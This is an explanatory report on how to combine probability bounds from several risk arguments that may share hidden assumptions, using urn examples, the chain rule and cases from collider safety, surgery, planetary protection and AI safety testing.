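# Combining probability bounds from several arguments that share hidden assumptions

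## What a probability bound says, and why an argument can fail

When a catastrophe has never happened, nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. People who assess such risks, whether from a particle collider or from advanced AI, have to rely on arguments instead. These arguments often give a probability bound, meaning an upper limit on the probability of the catastrophe. Serious risks tend to prompt more than one argument, and so more than one bound, and someone then has to work out what the bounds imply together.

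In the simplest case, two teams study the same possible catastrophe and use quite different arguments to conclude that its probability is at most one in a thousand. Someone who reads both reports might multiply the figures and conclude that the probability is at most one in a million, just as we multiply a half by a half to get the probability of heads on two coin tosses. This is sometimes legitimate, depending on what each team's number is the probability of and how far we can trust the reasoning behind it.

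### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound on a probability limits how large it can be without estimating its value. Similarly, a parcel promised to weigh under two kilos may weigh only a few grams. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) devotes a section to this distinction. The bounds he examined rest on the fact that astronomers have not seen certain effects they ought to have seen if the risk were larger than some value. The actual risk could be anywhere below that value, and may be zero.

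For contrast, Kent recalls a remark that an interviewer attributed to Arthur Compton, who worked on the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton had reportedly decided to stop the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as setting fire to the atmosphere, proved greater than three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. The calculated figure is an estimate of the actual risk, and Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced it.

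Unlike two estimates, two upper bounds on the same probability can never contradict each other. If one team gives a bound of one in ten and another gives one in a thousand, both may be right. Kent proposes judging a bound by its worst case, which means asking whether you would go ahead if you knew that the probability was exactly equal to the bound. If you would not, the bound alone is not enough to justify going ahead. People are then tempted to multiply bounds. One in a thousand is a dreadful risk to take with the whole planet, but if a second report gives the same bound, multiplying the two gives one in a million, which sounds much better.

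### The rules of probability that the question needs

Durham University's lecture notes *Conditional probability and independence* contain an example that illustrates most of the remaining terms. It rains on half of all days. If it rains, Charlie the cat goes outside with probability 1/10; if it is dry, he goes outside with probability 3/5. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true.

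The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen: the first one's probability, times each later one's probability given those before it. Rain with the cat outside has probability 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20. A dry day with the cat outside has probability 1/2 × 3/5, or 6/20. Since every day is either wet or dry, adding the two gives the probability that Charlie goes out at all, 7/20. (Textbooks call this addition the law of total probability.)

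Two events are independent when learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Rain and the cat's outings are not independent. But if you draw a card from a shuffled pack and learn that it is red, the chance that it is an ace is still 1 in 13, so colour and being an ace are independent, and the chance of a red ace is 1/2 × 1/13. The chain rule reduces to multiplying the separate probabilities only when the events are independent.

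Joint failure is the event that all the arguments fail, like two alarm clocks that both fail to ring on the same morning. By the chain rule, the probability that both clocks fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the clocks share a socket, the second factor may be large no matter how reliable each clock is by itself.

### Three ways for an argument to fail

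In this report, an argument is sound when its theory, model and calculations are all good enough for its conclusion to hold. The division into theory, model and calculations comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the main source on the subject. The definition requires "good enough" rather than "true" because a theory that is not exactly right, such as Newton's mechanics, can still be accurate enough for many purposes.

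Each part can fail on its own, and Ord and colleagues give an example of each. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was supplying more heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

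The chain rule then gives the probability that an argument is sound as the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues treat the calculations as independent of the rest, which is reasonable because arithmetic can be done correctly whether or not the assumptions are good. They don't treat the theory and model as independent of each other, and they give Kelvin as the reason, since his model ignored radioactivity because his theory did not include it. If each of the three parts has a one in a thousand chance of being bad, given that those before it are good, the argument has about a three in a thousand chance of failing.

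An argument fails when it is unsound. Its conclusion may still be true, just as a pupil can make two mistakes that cancel out and get the right answer. A flaw in a safety argument therefore removes a reason for thinking the catastrophe unlikely, without making the catastrophe likely.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The formula of Ord and colleagues is

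P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

This is the same calculation as in the cat example, with "sound" and "unsound" in place of "wet" and "dry". A decision-maker wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe, but the experts have supplied only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. They could hardly have done otherwise. They can guard against the failure of one step by adding another route to the same point, but no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that takes a further, higher-level argument about the first.

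In their worked example a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks very solid, and a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. (Ord and colleagues think that optimistic, judging by how often journals retract papers.) Even if it is flawed, the reader still thinks the catastrophe unlikely, and again says one in a thousand. The formula gives

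P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

The first term is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

If the experts improve their result from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total is still one in a million. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would not change the total, because it would make only the first term zero. In an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Toby Ord pointed to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who took Newtonian mechanics to be the final theory. They would have answered zero if anyone had asked them how likely an experiment was to bend space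 and time.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X given not A) is usually the harder of the formula's two unknowns to evaluate, and the value of one in a thousand in their example is only illustrative. A reader who has no idea what value to use can still get a bound by setting it to 1, its largest possible value. The probability of catastrophe is then at most the reported figure plus the chance that the argument is flawed, which in the example is slightly over one in a thousand. A later work of legal scholarship, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), reasons this way about collider safety and concludes that the ceiling on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. Kent's distinction applies here too, since a reader can accept a ceiling of one in a thousand without believing that the chance is one in a thousand.

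The extra term matters little for ordinary risks. It might turn a reported probability of around 10% into 10.001%, and an additional one in a million chance of a house fire is not worth investigating. But it matters a great deal to the reader with the two reports. Suppose an argument has a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance of happening if it is. The extra term is then one in ten thousand. That increases a reported probability of one in a thousand by about a tenth, but it makes a claim of one in a million wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Multiplying two bounds is itself an argument that can be flawed.

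### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a closely related distinction. In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Your own confidence, outside it, should be a good deal lower, because there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that a political scientist got thoroughly confused, a programmer left in a bug that ruined the result, or someone on the website's staff swapped the two candidates' numbers.

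Doubting the model raises the challenger's near-zero probability, even though the bug may have hidden an even better chance for the incumbent. Alexander argues that a flawed model takes you back towards what you would have believed without it, which is 50% for a two-way race you know nothing about. If you trust the model 99%, the challenger has at least a 1% × 50% chance, or one in two hundred, however close to 100% the model puts the incumbent's chance. His rule of thumb is that 99% trust in an argument can cut a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. Ord and colleagues argue more briefly that when the reported probability is almost zero, practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument can only raise the total.

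The rule assumes that when you learn an argument is flawed, your probability of catastrophe returns to what it was before you heard the argument. That is often reasonable. But if the flaw is an overlooked route to the catastrophe, this probability is too low, because discovering the route is itself evidence of danger.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist calculation that put the odds against a living cell assembling by chance at 10 to the power 4,478,296 to 1. He grants that the arithmetic is probably correct, but the calculation did not account for the possibility that it did not apply to how life arose.

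### If every argument might fail

This reasoning can seem to prove too much, since it may imply that nobody is ever justified in believing a very low probability. Every argument has some chance of being flawed, including any new argument offered to support the old one.

A very low probability can be reasonable. The chance that a given player wins a fair lottery with a billion tickets is one in a billion, and Alexander sees no need to raise that figure in case he has misunderstood lotteries. The draw may be crooked, but nothing suggests that it is crooked in this player's favour. One in a billion is a sensible starting estimate here, and no argument was needed to lower it from a higher one. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about the fear that dropping a pencil might end the world. No plausible mechanism links the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world,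 and the two worries cancel.

David Hume raised an older and more damaging form of this worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739. He asked that we check each judgement against the record of how often our understanding has deceived us. Each check is itself a judgement that needs checking, and Hume thought that repeating the process would leave nothing of the original probability. The formula does not support this conclusion, because P(X) is a weighted average of P(X given A) and P(X given not A). Further doubts about the argument change only the weights, so P(X) always stays between those two numbers.

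Ord and colleagues consider how doubt about their own paper would affect its conclusion. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the reported probability of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that their revised figure of one in a million is right. The weighted average is about one in ten million, which is a tenth of their revised figure but still a hundred times the reported one.

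They reply directly to the objection by picturing the chance that the first argument is unsound as a grey area, in which the amount of risk is unknown. No argument can remove this area completely. But they write that a second argument shrinks it if the two are independent, because both are less likely to fail than the first is. The remaining grey area may be acceptable once it is small enough for the stakes.

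In the example, two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, have a one in a million chance of both being flawed. If the catastrophe would still have only a one in a thousand chance when both are flawed, the second argument lowers the flaw term from one in a million to one in a billion. A reader can then accept a probability close to the one originally reported.

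The grey area shrinks as long as the second argument has some chance of holding when the first has failed. It shrinks by the factor of a thousand only if the two arguments are fully independent, which can be hard to achieve. In a footnote, Kent considers adding theoretical arguments for a collider's safety to the bounds from astronomical evidence. But Kent warns that the two are not independent, because the bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions, and their derivation may be wrong if the theory is wrong.

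## Asking what each number bounds, with three urns

Someone combining two probability bounds has to find out what each one bounds before asking whether the arguments behind them are independent. "At most one in a thousand" might describe the chance of the catastrophe itself, an accident rate inferred from a long run of tests without an accident, or the chance that an argument is wrong. Each case calls for different arithmetic. Urns full of balls make this easy to see, because we can imagine tipping out the balls and counting them.

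### Two proofs about the same balls

An urn holds 1,000 balls, and drawing a red one stands for the catastrophe. Two inspectors who have never met examine the urn by different methods, and each proves that at most 10 of the balls are red. The chance of drawing red is then at most 1%. Multiplying the two bounds to get 0.01% would be a mistake, because the urn may hold exactly 10 red balls. In that case both proofs are correct, and the chance of drawing red is 1%, a hundred times the product.

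Since 0.01% of 1,000 balls is a tenth of a ball, multiplying would turn two proofs that at most 10 balls are red into a proof that none are. Multiplying would make even very weak bounds strong. If ten inspectors each prove that at most half the balls are red, the product of their bounds is less than 0.1%, but all ten proofs are consistent with an urn that has 500 red balls.

When two sound arguments bound the same quantity, the smaller bound applies and the larger one adds nothing, no matter how independent the inspectors are. Their independence doesn't lower the 1% bound, but it does make it more trustworthy, because two people who work separately are less likely to both be wrong.

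The rule assumes that both proofs are sound, but a reader may trust one inspector more than the other. Suppose a completely reliable inspector proves that at most 30 balls are red, while a careless one, who is wrong one time in five, says at most 10. The formula of Ord and colleagues then gives an upper bound of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%, or 1.4%, between the two inspectors' bounds.

It also matters whether the inspectors were counting the same thing. If one proved that at most 10 balls are red and the other that at most 10 are green, and either colour means disaster, we have to add the bounds, so the chance of disaster is at most 2%.

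Sometimes the reasoning behind two bounds supports a lower figure than either bound. Suppose the first inspector proved that every red ball is among the ten heaviest, and the second proved that every red ball is among the ten with a rough surface. If only one ball is in both groups, no other ball can be red, so the chance of red is at most 0.1%. We get this figure by comparing the two groups, and multiplying the two percentages would not give it.

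Jacob Bernoulli described a very similar case in *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713; translated in Sung 1966, *Translations from James Bernoulli*). Somebody stabs a man to death in a brawl, and trustworthy witnesses report that the killer wore a black cloak and had red hair. Gracchus is one of four men in black cloaks and one of three with red hair. The cloak alone makes the odds of his guilt 1 to 3, and the hair alone makes them 1 to 2. One of Bernoulli's rules for combining evidence would multiply these to get odds of 1 to 6, making Gracchus probably innocent. But he is the only man in both groups, so he must be the killer. Bernoulli explains that the two clues are parts of a single proof, and he warns that proofs can look distinct when they are not.

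### A thousand draws and no red

Now suppose nobody can open the urn or prove anything about its contents. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back, stir, and draw again. After 1,000 draws you have not seen a red ball. There may still be some in the urn, but they can't be very common.

Let p be the share of balls that are red. A single draw misses red with probability 1 − p. Because you put the ball back and stir each time, the draws are independent, and the chance of missing red n times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual convention is to find the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

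(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n = 1,000 the solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. If the share of red balls were any larger, you would draw no red balls in 1,000 draws less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.3% an upper limit at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method. If many people apply it to many urns, at least 95% of them will get a limit no lower than the true share. So this bound is weaker than the inspectors' bound, which is certain if their proofs are sound.

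When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is called the "rule of three" and is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion to 1975. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. The shortcut is good even for small numbers. After 20 operations without a death, it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14%.

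The same arithmetic now appears in proposals for testing AI systems. In *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether a system is fit to deploy, Srivastava (2026) lists how many failure-free trials are needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below a given level. The number is 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

If a colleague draws another 1,000 balls from your urn and also finds no red, the two of you have 2,000 clean draws, and the limit falls from 0.3% to about 0.15%. Multiplying the two 0.3% limits would give 0.0009%, which would take more than 300,000 clean draws to justify.

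Something does multiply here, namely the probability of the evidence. If 0.3% of the balls were red, each run would have about a 5% chance of being clean, and both would be clean only 0.25% of the time. You can therefore keep the limit at 0.3% and raise your confidence in it from 95% to 99.75%, or you can keep the confidence at 95% and lower the limit to 0.15%. At 0.15%, each run has about a 22% chance of being clean, and 22% of 22% is about 5%. (Statisticians call the probability of the evidence, for a given value of p, the likelihood of that value, and multiplying likelihoods from separate runs is entirely proper.)

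Eypasch's surgical figures show how far wrong the other multiplication could go. None of the published series he examined included a major blood vessel injury in which a patient lost a limb or died. The rule of three put the upper limit between 4 in 1,000 and 12 in 100, depending on the series. Those two limits correspond to series of about 750 and 25 patients. If all these patients faced the same risk, pooling them gives 775 operations and a limit of 3.9 in 1,000, whereas multiplying the two limits would suggest a risk below 1 in 2,000. The smaller series barely changes the pooled limit because it adds only 25 operations. Eypasch also points out that a high limit from a small series doesn't mean that those surgeons' patients were in more danger.

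Suppose instead that the two clean runs come from different urns, that the catastrophe requires a red ball from each, and that what you draw from one has no influence on what you draw from the other. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the two shares of red balls, so multiplying the two limits gives a valid upper bound of about nine in a million. This bound is too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule of three, warns that the pessimism builds up beyond the intended 5% when people combine such figures. For the true probability to be as high as nine in a million, the two shares would have to add up to at least 0.6%, and both runs would then be clean at most 0.25% of the time. The actual 95% confidence limit is a little over two in a million.

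People make a related mistake when they use a clean record to predict the future. *A toy model for technological existential risk* compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn in which a black ball means catastrophe. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. The post uses Laplace's rule, which initially treats every possible share of black balls as equally likely, to estimate the chance that the next ball is black. After 1,000 draws without a black ball, the rule gives 1 in 1,002.

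The chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50%. Treating each later draw as having the same 1 in 1,002 chance would give about 63%, which is too high because, according to the post, every further clean draw is a reason to lower the estimate. The draws would be independent only for someone who already knew what was in the urn.

Laplace's starting assumption is open to question, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different ways of assuming nothing in advance can give conflicting answers. It recommends using whatever you already know about the urn. It also warns that choosing a 95% limit to be cautious may backfire when the limit is used in a further calculation. Drug labels provide an example. When a side effect shows up only after a drug has gone on sale, companies following regulatory guidance calculate its frequency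 by applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the earlier trials. With 3,000 patients, the figure is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. The limit is correct, but the label presents it as an estimate, which the drug-safety review acknowledges can make side effects look more common than they are.

### Chalk marks and ink marks

In the last urn, the figures apply to the arguments rather than the catastrophe. Each of the 1,000 balls stands for one way the world might be, and nobody knows which ball is the real one. Ten balls have a chalk mark, which means argument one fails in that world, and ten have an ink mark, which means argument two fails. Suppose for simplicity that each argument completely rules out the catastrophe wherever it is sound. The catastrophe can then happen only on a ball with both marks, where both arguments fail (joint failure).

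The number of balls with both marks could be anything from 0 to 10. If someone picked the ten balls to ink at random, ignoring the chalk, each chalked ball had a 1 in 100 chance of being inked. On average, 0.1 balls would then carry both marks, giving a joint failure probability of 1 in 10,000. This is the product of 1% and 1%, and multiplying them is sensible here.

The number of balls with both marks must be whole, so it can't be a tenth in any actual urn. If people marked many urns at random in this way, about nine in ten would have no ball with both marks, and nearly all the rest would have exactly one. In a larger urn of 10,000 balls, with 100 marks of each kind, the marks are exactly independent when one ball has both.

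But the marks may not be random. Perhaps both arguments fail on the same ten balls because both depend on the same theory, and on those balls the theory is false. The joint failure probability is then 1%, and the second argument has not reduced it at all. Or perhaps the second argument's author set out to cover the cases where the first one fails, and succeeded. No ball then carries both marks, which is even better than independence. Knowing only that there are ten marks of each kind, we can't tell which of these urns we have. Srivastava gives a range of this sort for two safeguards on an AI system when nobody knows how their failures are related. (The general formula for such ranges is due to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.)

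Bernoulli also multiplied the chances of failure. He called a proof "pure" if it proves nothing either way in the cases where it doesn't establish its conclusion, which is close to what argument failure means here. If two pure proofs each fail in 10 cases out of 1,000, his rule leaves a doubt of 10 × 10 out of 1,000 × 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

In his derivation, he considers the cases in which the second proof establishes nothing, leaving only the first to rely on. In Sung's translation, he gives the first proof its ordinary weight in those cases. That is correct only if the first proof fails no more often there than elsewhere. In terms of the urn, he assumed that chalk is no more common among the inked balls than in the urn as a whole, but we need to find out whether that is true.

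We can sometimes measure the overlap in AI systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured the correlation between the results of AI agents used together so that one can succeed where another fails. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the agents always succeed or fail together, the values were between 0.58 and 0.92. In the urn, correlations of that size would put both marks on roughly six to nine of the ten balls, whereas under independence we would expect a tenth of a ball. Safety arguments are not AI agents, and the correlation between two arguments could be much lower. But the example shows that multiplying the failure probabilities can give far too much credit to a backup that mostly fails at the same time as the thing it backs up.

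The two teams each report that a catastrophe has a probability of at most one in a thousand. If both figures are bounds on the probability of the catastrophe, the teams are like the two inspectors, and the combined bound is still one in a thousand. A figure of one in a million could be right only if one in a thousand were each argument's chance of failing and the failures were independent. The teams probably haven't reported their arguments' chances of failing, so a reader who wants to multiply those chances will usually have to estimate them first.

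### What the urns leave out

An urn holds a definite set of balls, each equally likely to be drawn. Bernoulli thought this was true of almost nothing outside games of chance, whose inventors had taken care to make the cases countable and equally likely. He asked who could ever determine the number of diseases that might attack a human body, or how much more likely one is to kill than another. He proposed learning from experience instead. In his example, 200 out of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a man named Titius died within ten years, so Titius is about twice as likely to die in that time as to survive it.

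This doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once. We have no record of 300 similar planets, and people can reasonably disagree about which planets would count as similar. Even when there are cases to count, it may be unclear which ones are relevant. In another of Bernoulli's examples, someone suspects that a notary has put a false date on a contract. Perhaps 49 notaries in 50 would never do this, so if we know only that he is a notary, the contract seems 98% likely to be genuine. This notary also has a bad reputation and stood to make a large profit, so Bernoulli says we should no longer count him among the 49.

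If there is nothing to count, we might list the possibilities and treat them as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how we draw up the list. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on the risk that AI destroys humanity, describes a case where disaster happens only if four protections all fail. A person with no evidence either way might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes the chance of disaster 6.25%. Now suppose the last protection, human oversight of AI, could succeed in either of two ways, and one of them is impossible if an earlier protection, the alignment of AI with human aims, has already failed. Someone equally unsure about the two ways would give oversight a 75% chance of failing in that situation, which raises the chance of disaster to about 9.4%. The estimate rises because the person has divided one possibility into two, without learning anything about AI.

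When the subject is a one-off catastrophe, the shares of marked balls have to stand for degrees of belief. If you say an argument has a 1% chance of failing, you are as confident in it as you would be of drawing an unmarked ball from an urn in which 10 of the 1,000 balls are marked. Bernoulli defined probability as a degree of certainty and noted that it depends on what a person knows. Eclipses were as unpredictable as storms until astronomers learned to calculate them. Two careful people with different information can therefore imagine different urns without either being mistaken.

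The rule about the smaller bound still holds. If two arguments each show that your degree of belief in a catastrophe should be at most 1%, a belief of exactly 1% is consistent with both. The overlap between the chalk and ink marks is harder to measure, because there is no longer an urn whose balls we can count. Anyone who multiplies the chances that two arguments fail is making a judgement about that overlap, and has to support it by examining what the two arguments assume.

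## When multiplying the bounds is valid

A product of small numbers can be a valid bound on the probability of a catastrophe. The numbers may be the probabilities of successive steps towards the catastrophe, or the probabilities that arguments which would each rule it out fail. They may also measure how strongly separate pieces of evidence count against it. Each kind of product is valid only under a certain condition, which is not always independence.

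### Steps on one path

Some catastrophes can happen only after other things have gone wrong. Suppose the catastrophe X requires an event E1 and then an event E2. X can't be more probable than the two events together, so by the chain rule

P(X) ≤ P(E1) × P(E2 given E1)

If both factors are at most one in a thousand, P(X) is at most one in a million. E1 and E2 don't have to be independent, because the second factor is the probability of E2 given E1, which already accounts for any connection between them.

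Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, analyse extinction in this way. In their model a risk has to get through three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild. They write c for the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g for the probability that it gets past response once it is past prevention, and e for the probability that it gets past resilience once it is past response. The probability of extinction is

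p = c × g × e

As an invented example, suppose a new pathogen has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. If it does, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and if that happens, a 1 in 500 chance that nobody survives. The probability of extinction is then 1 in 100,000.

Halving any of these factors halves p if the other two stay the same, but they may change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between the layers out of their model, though they give an example of one. Travel restrictions in a pandemic might strengthen the response but weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment.

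The usual mistake with this kind of product is to use a probability for ordinary circumstances where the formula needs a conditional one. Few disasters become global, but a large asteroid strike almost certainly would, so for that risk g is close to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Multiplying the chance of such a diversion by the everyday chance of a runway collision would have given far too low a figure. In longer chains, people often forget to raise the later factors after supposing that the earlier steps have happened, which is part of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

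A paper's wording can encourage this mistake. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, correctly writes the three-layer model as a product of conditional probabilities, but calls the factors "independent" when he extends it to any number of layers. The formula doesn't require independence, and a reader who takes the word literally may use unconditional probabilities for the later factors.

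Planners of space missions have argued over the same point. NASA requires that a mission have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing even one living microbe from Earth into an ocean on another world. In 2000 a report by the US National Research Council gave a sample calculation for Jupiter's moon Europa, which multiplied the number of microbes on a spacecraft by survival fractions and other factors. The result was 3.8 in 100,000, within the limit. The National Research Council (2012) rejected this method in *Binary Decision Trees*, partly because the factors overlapped. The calculation had separate factors for surviving the journey and surviving the radiation near Europa, but many of the microbes that the radiation would kill have already died on the way.

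Suppose one microbe in a thousand is tough enough to survive the journey, and these same microbes are the only ones that would survive the radiation. Then one in a thousand survives both, but multiplying the two fractions gives one in a million. The second factor should be the fraction of the journey's survivors that also survive the radiation, which here is 1.

The Council recommended that nobody multiply such factors unless the data establish, among other things, the "mutual independence of every factor". The chain rule doesn't require independence. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (McCoy, DiNicola, Everline and colleagues, 2021) used conditional factors. Its best estimate of the chance that the Clipper spacecraft accidentally hits Europa was 1.25%. Given an impact, the estimated chance that geological activity reworks the contaminated ground by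 the year 3000 was 0.266%. Given both, the estimated chance that a microbe survives was 67.5%. The product is about 2.2 in 100,000, which meets the requirement.

Conditional factors can still have wrong values, and the Council had also complained that nobody knew most of its factors to within several powers of ten. *Protecting ocean worlds* (Smith and Hendrickson, 2022) reports that an earlier version of the Clipper calculation gave 1.5 in 10,000, which exceeded the limit. With the worst-case inputs of McCoy and colleagues, the product is about 8 in 10,000. Multiplying best estimates only gives another estimate, so every factor has to be a bound for the product to be a probability bound. Setting an unknown factor to 1 is the safe choice, and doing this for microbe survival raises the best estimate only from 2.2 to 3.3 in 100,000.

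A product of steps also covers only one path to the catastrophe. If there are other paths, their probabilities have to be added. Howes gives a formula for the total risk from several sources that assumes the sources are independent, but the plain sum is an upper bound even if they are not.

### Arguments that each rule the catastrophe out

Now suppose, as with the chalk and ink marks, that each of two arguments, A1 and A2, rules out the catastrophe wherever it is sound. X then requires joint failure, so

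P(X) ≤ P(not A1) × P(not A2 given not A1)

This is the chain rule again, with argument failures in place of physical events.

People usually judge an argument by itself. A reviewer who gives the second argument a one in a thousand chance of failing has estimated P(not A2), but the formula requires P(not A2 given not A1). We can still use the reviewer's figure if the first argument's failure doesn't make the second more likely to fail. Independent arguments meet this condition, as do arguments that tend to fail in different circumstances. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, because in either order the condition means that the probability of both failing is no greater than the product of their separate probabilities of failing.

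How much protection several AI safety techniques give together also depends on how far their failures coincide, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out. (Engineers use a similar product for a "possibly perfect" backup, meaning one that may contain no faults at all.)

Checking that each pair of arguments fails independently isn't enough to justify multiplying the bounds for three arguments. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Argument one fails if the first coin lands heads, argument two fails if the second lands heads, and argument three fails if the coins match. Each argument fails half the time, and any two of the failures are independent, so multiplying gives a joint failure probability of 1/8. But all three arguments fail whenever both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. The third factor has to be the chance that argument three fails given that the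 other two have failed, which here is 1. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, find a similar problem when they combine three or more proofs that share uncertain premises, because combining the proofs two at a time loses information needed for the correct answer.

### When a sound argument still leaves some risk

Few safety arguments show that a catastrophe is impossible. More often an argument shows, if it is sound, that the probability is very low. Let e1 be the highest probability that X could have if A1 is sound. The bound is then

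P(X) ≤ e1 + P(not A1) × P(X given not A1, A2) + P(not A1, not A2) × P(X given not A1, not A2)

The three terms cover every case: the first argument is sound, the first fails and the second is sound, or both fail. The first term's exact weight would be P(A1), and leaving out this weight can't make the total smaller. The second term's exact weight would be P(not A1, A2), which is at most P(not A1).

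In the example from Ord and colleagues, the one-in-a-billion report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Here we add a second argument. We assume that the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a million if the first argument has failed and the second is sound. If both have failed, we assume it is one in a thousand, as in the original example. The table gives each term in billionths for two values of P(not A2 given not A1).

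| | Second argument fails in 0.1% of the cases where the first has failed | Second argument fails in 1% of those cases |
|---|---|---|
| First argument sound | 1 | 1 |
| First fails, second sound | 1 | 1 |
| Both fail | 1 | 10 |
| Bound on P(X) | 3 | 12 |

With only the first argument, the total was about 1,000 billionths, so adding the second lowers the total a great deal even if it is ten times less reliable after the first has failed. A more cautious reader can set the probability of catastrophe after a joint failure to 1. The bound is then about one in a million in the first column and one in 100,000 in the second, and it depends almost entirely on the chance of joint failure.

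The figure in the middle row holds only if the second argument's bound of one in a million applies in the cases where the first argument has failed. Suppose the second team has shown only that the risk averages one in a million over all the cases where its own argument is sound. The first argument fails in about a thousandth of those cases, and the whole risk could be concentrated there, making the probability of catastrophe in them as high as one in a thousand. The middle row would then rise from 1 billionth to about 1,000 billionths, and the bound would return to roughly one in a million.

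A second argument is therefore most useful when it starts from the assumption that the first has failed. Ord and colleagues describe the main analysis of black-hole risks at the Large Hadron Collider as a sequence of such arguments, each partly filling the gap left by the one before.

### Evidence that lowers a probability

The third kind of product combines evidence. Suppose you give a catastrophe a probability of 1%, then learn of two reassuring findings, either of which alone would lower your probability to 0.1%. Multiplying the two 0.1% figures gives one in a million, but the correct figure is about 1 in 10,000.

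To see why, suppose that 10,000 of a million machines are dangerous. Every safe machine passes a certain test, and so does about one dangerous machine in ten. About 991,000 machines pass, of which about 1,000 are dangerous, so a machine that has passed has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. A second test of the same quality removes nine-tenths of the remaining dangerous machines, leaving about 100, or roughly 1 in 10,000 of the machines that pass both tests. Each test makes danger about ten times less likely. But the 0.1% also reflects that only 1% of the machines were dangerous to begin with, so multiplying 0.1% by 0.1% counts that twice.

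The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. In an example from the course notes of Orloff and Bloom, *Bayesian Updating*, odds of 2 for rain mean that rain is twice as likely as no rain. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the probability of getting that finding if X is true, divided by the probability of getting it if X is false. For two findings,

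odds of X afterwards = odds of X before × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2

This holds if the findings are independent given X and also independent given not X. By the chain rule, the probability of both findings given X is the probability of the first given X times the probability of the second given X and the first. If the findings are independent given X, that last factor is just the probability of the second given X. The same steps work for not X, and dividing one result by the other gives the rule. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, derives the rule this way and notes that the odds after the first finding become the starting odds for the second.

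In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the odds after one finding are 1 to 999. Each finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99/999, or about a tenth. Applying it twice gives odds of about 1 to 10,081.

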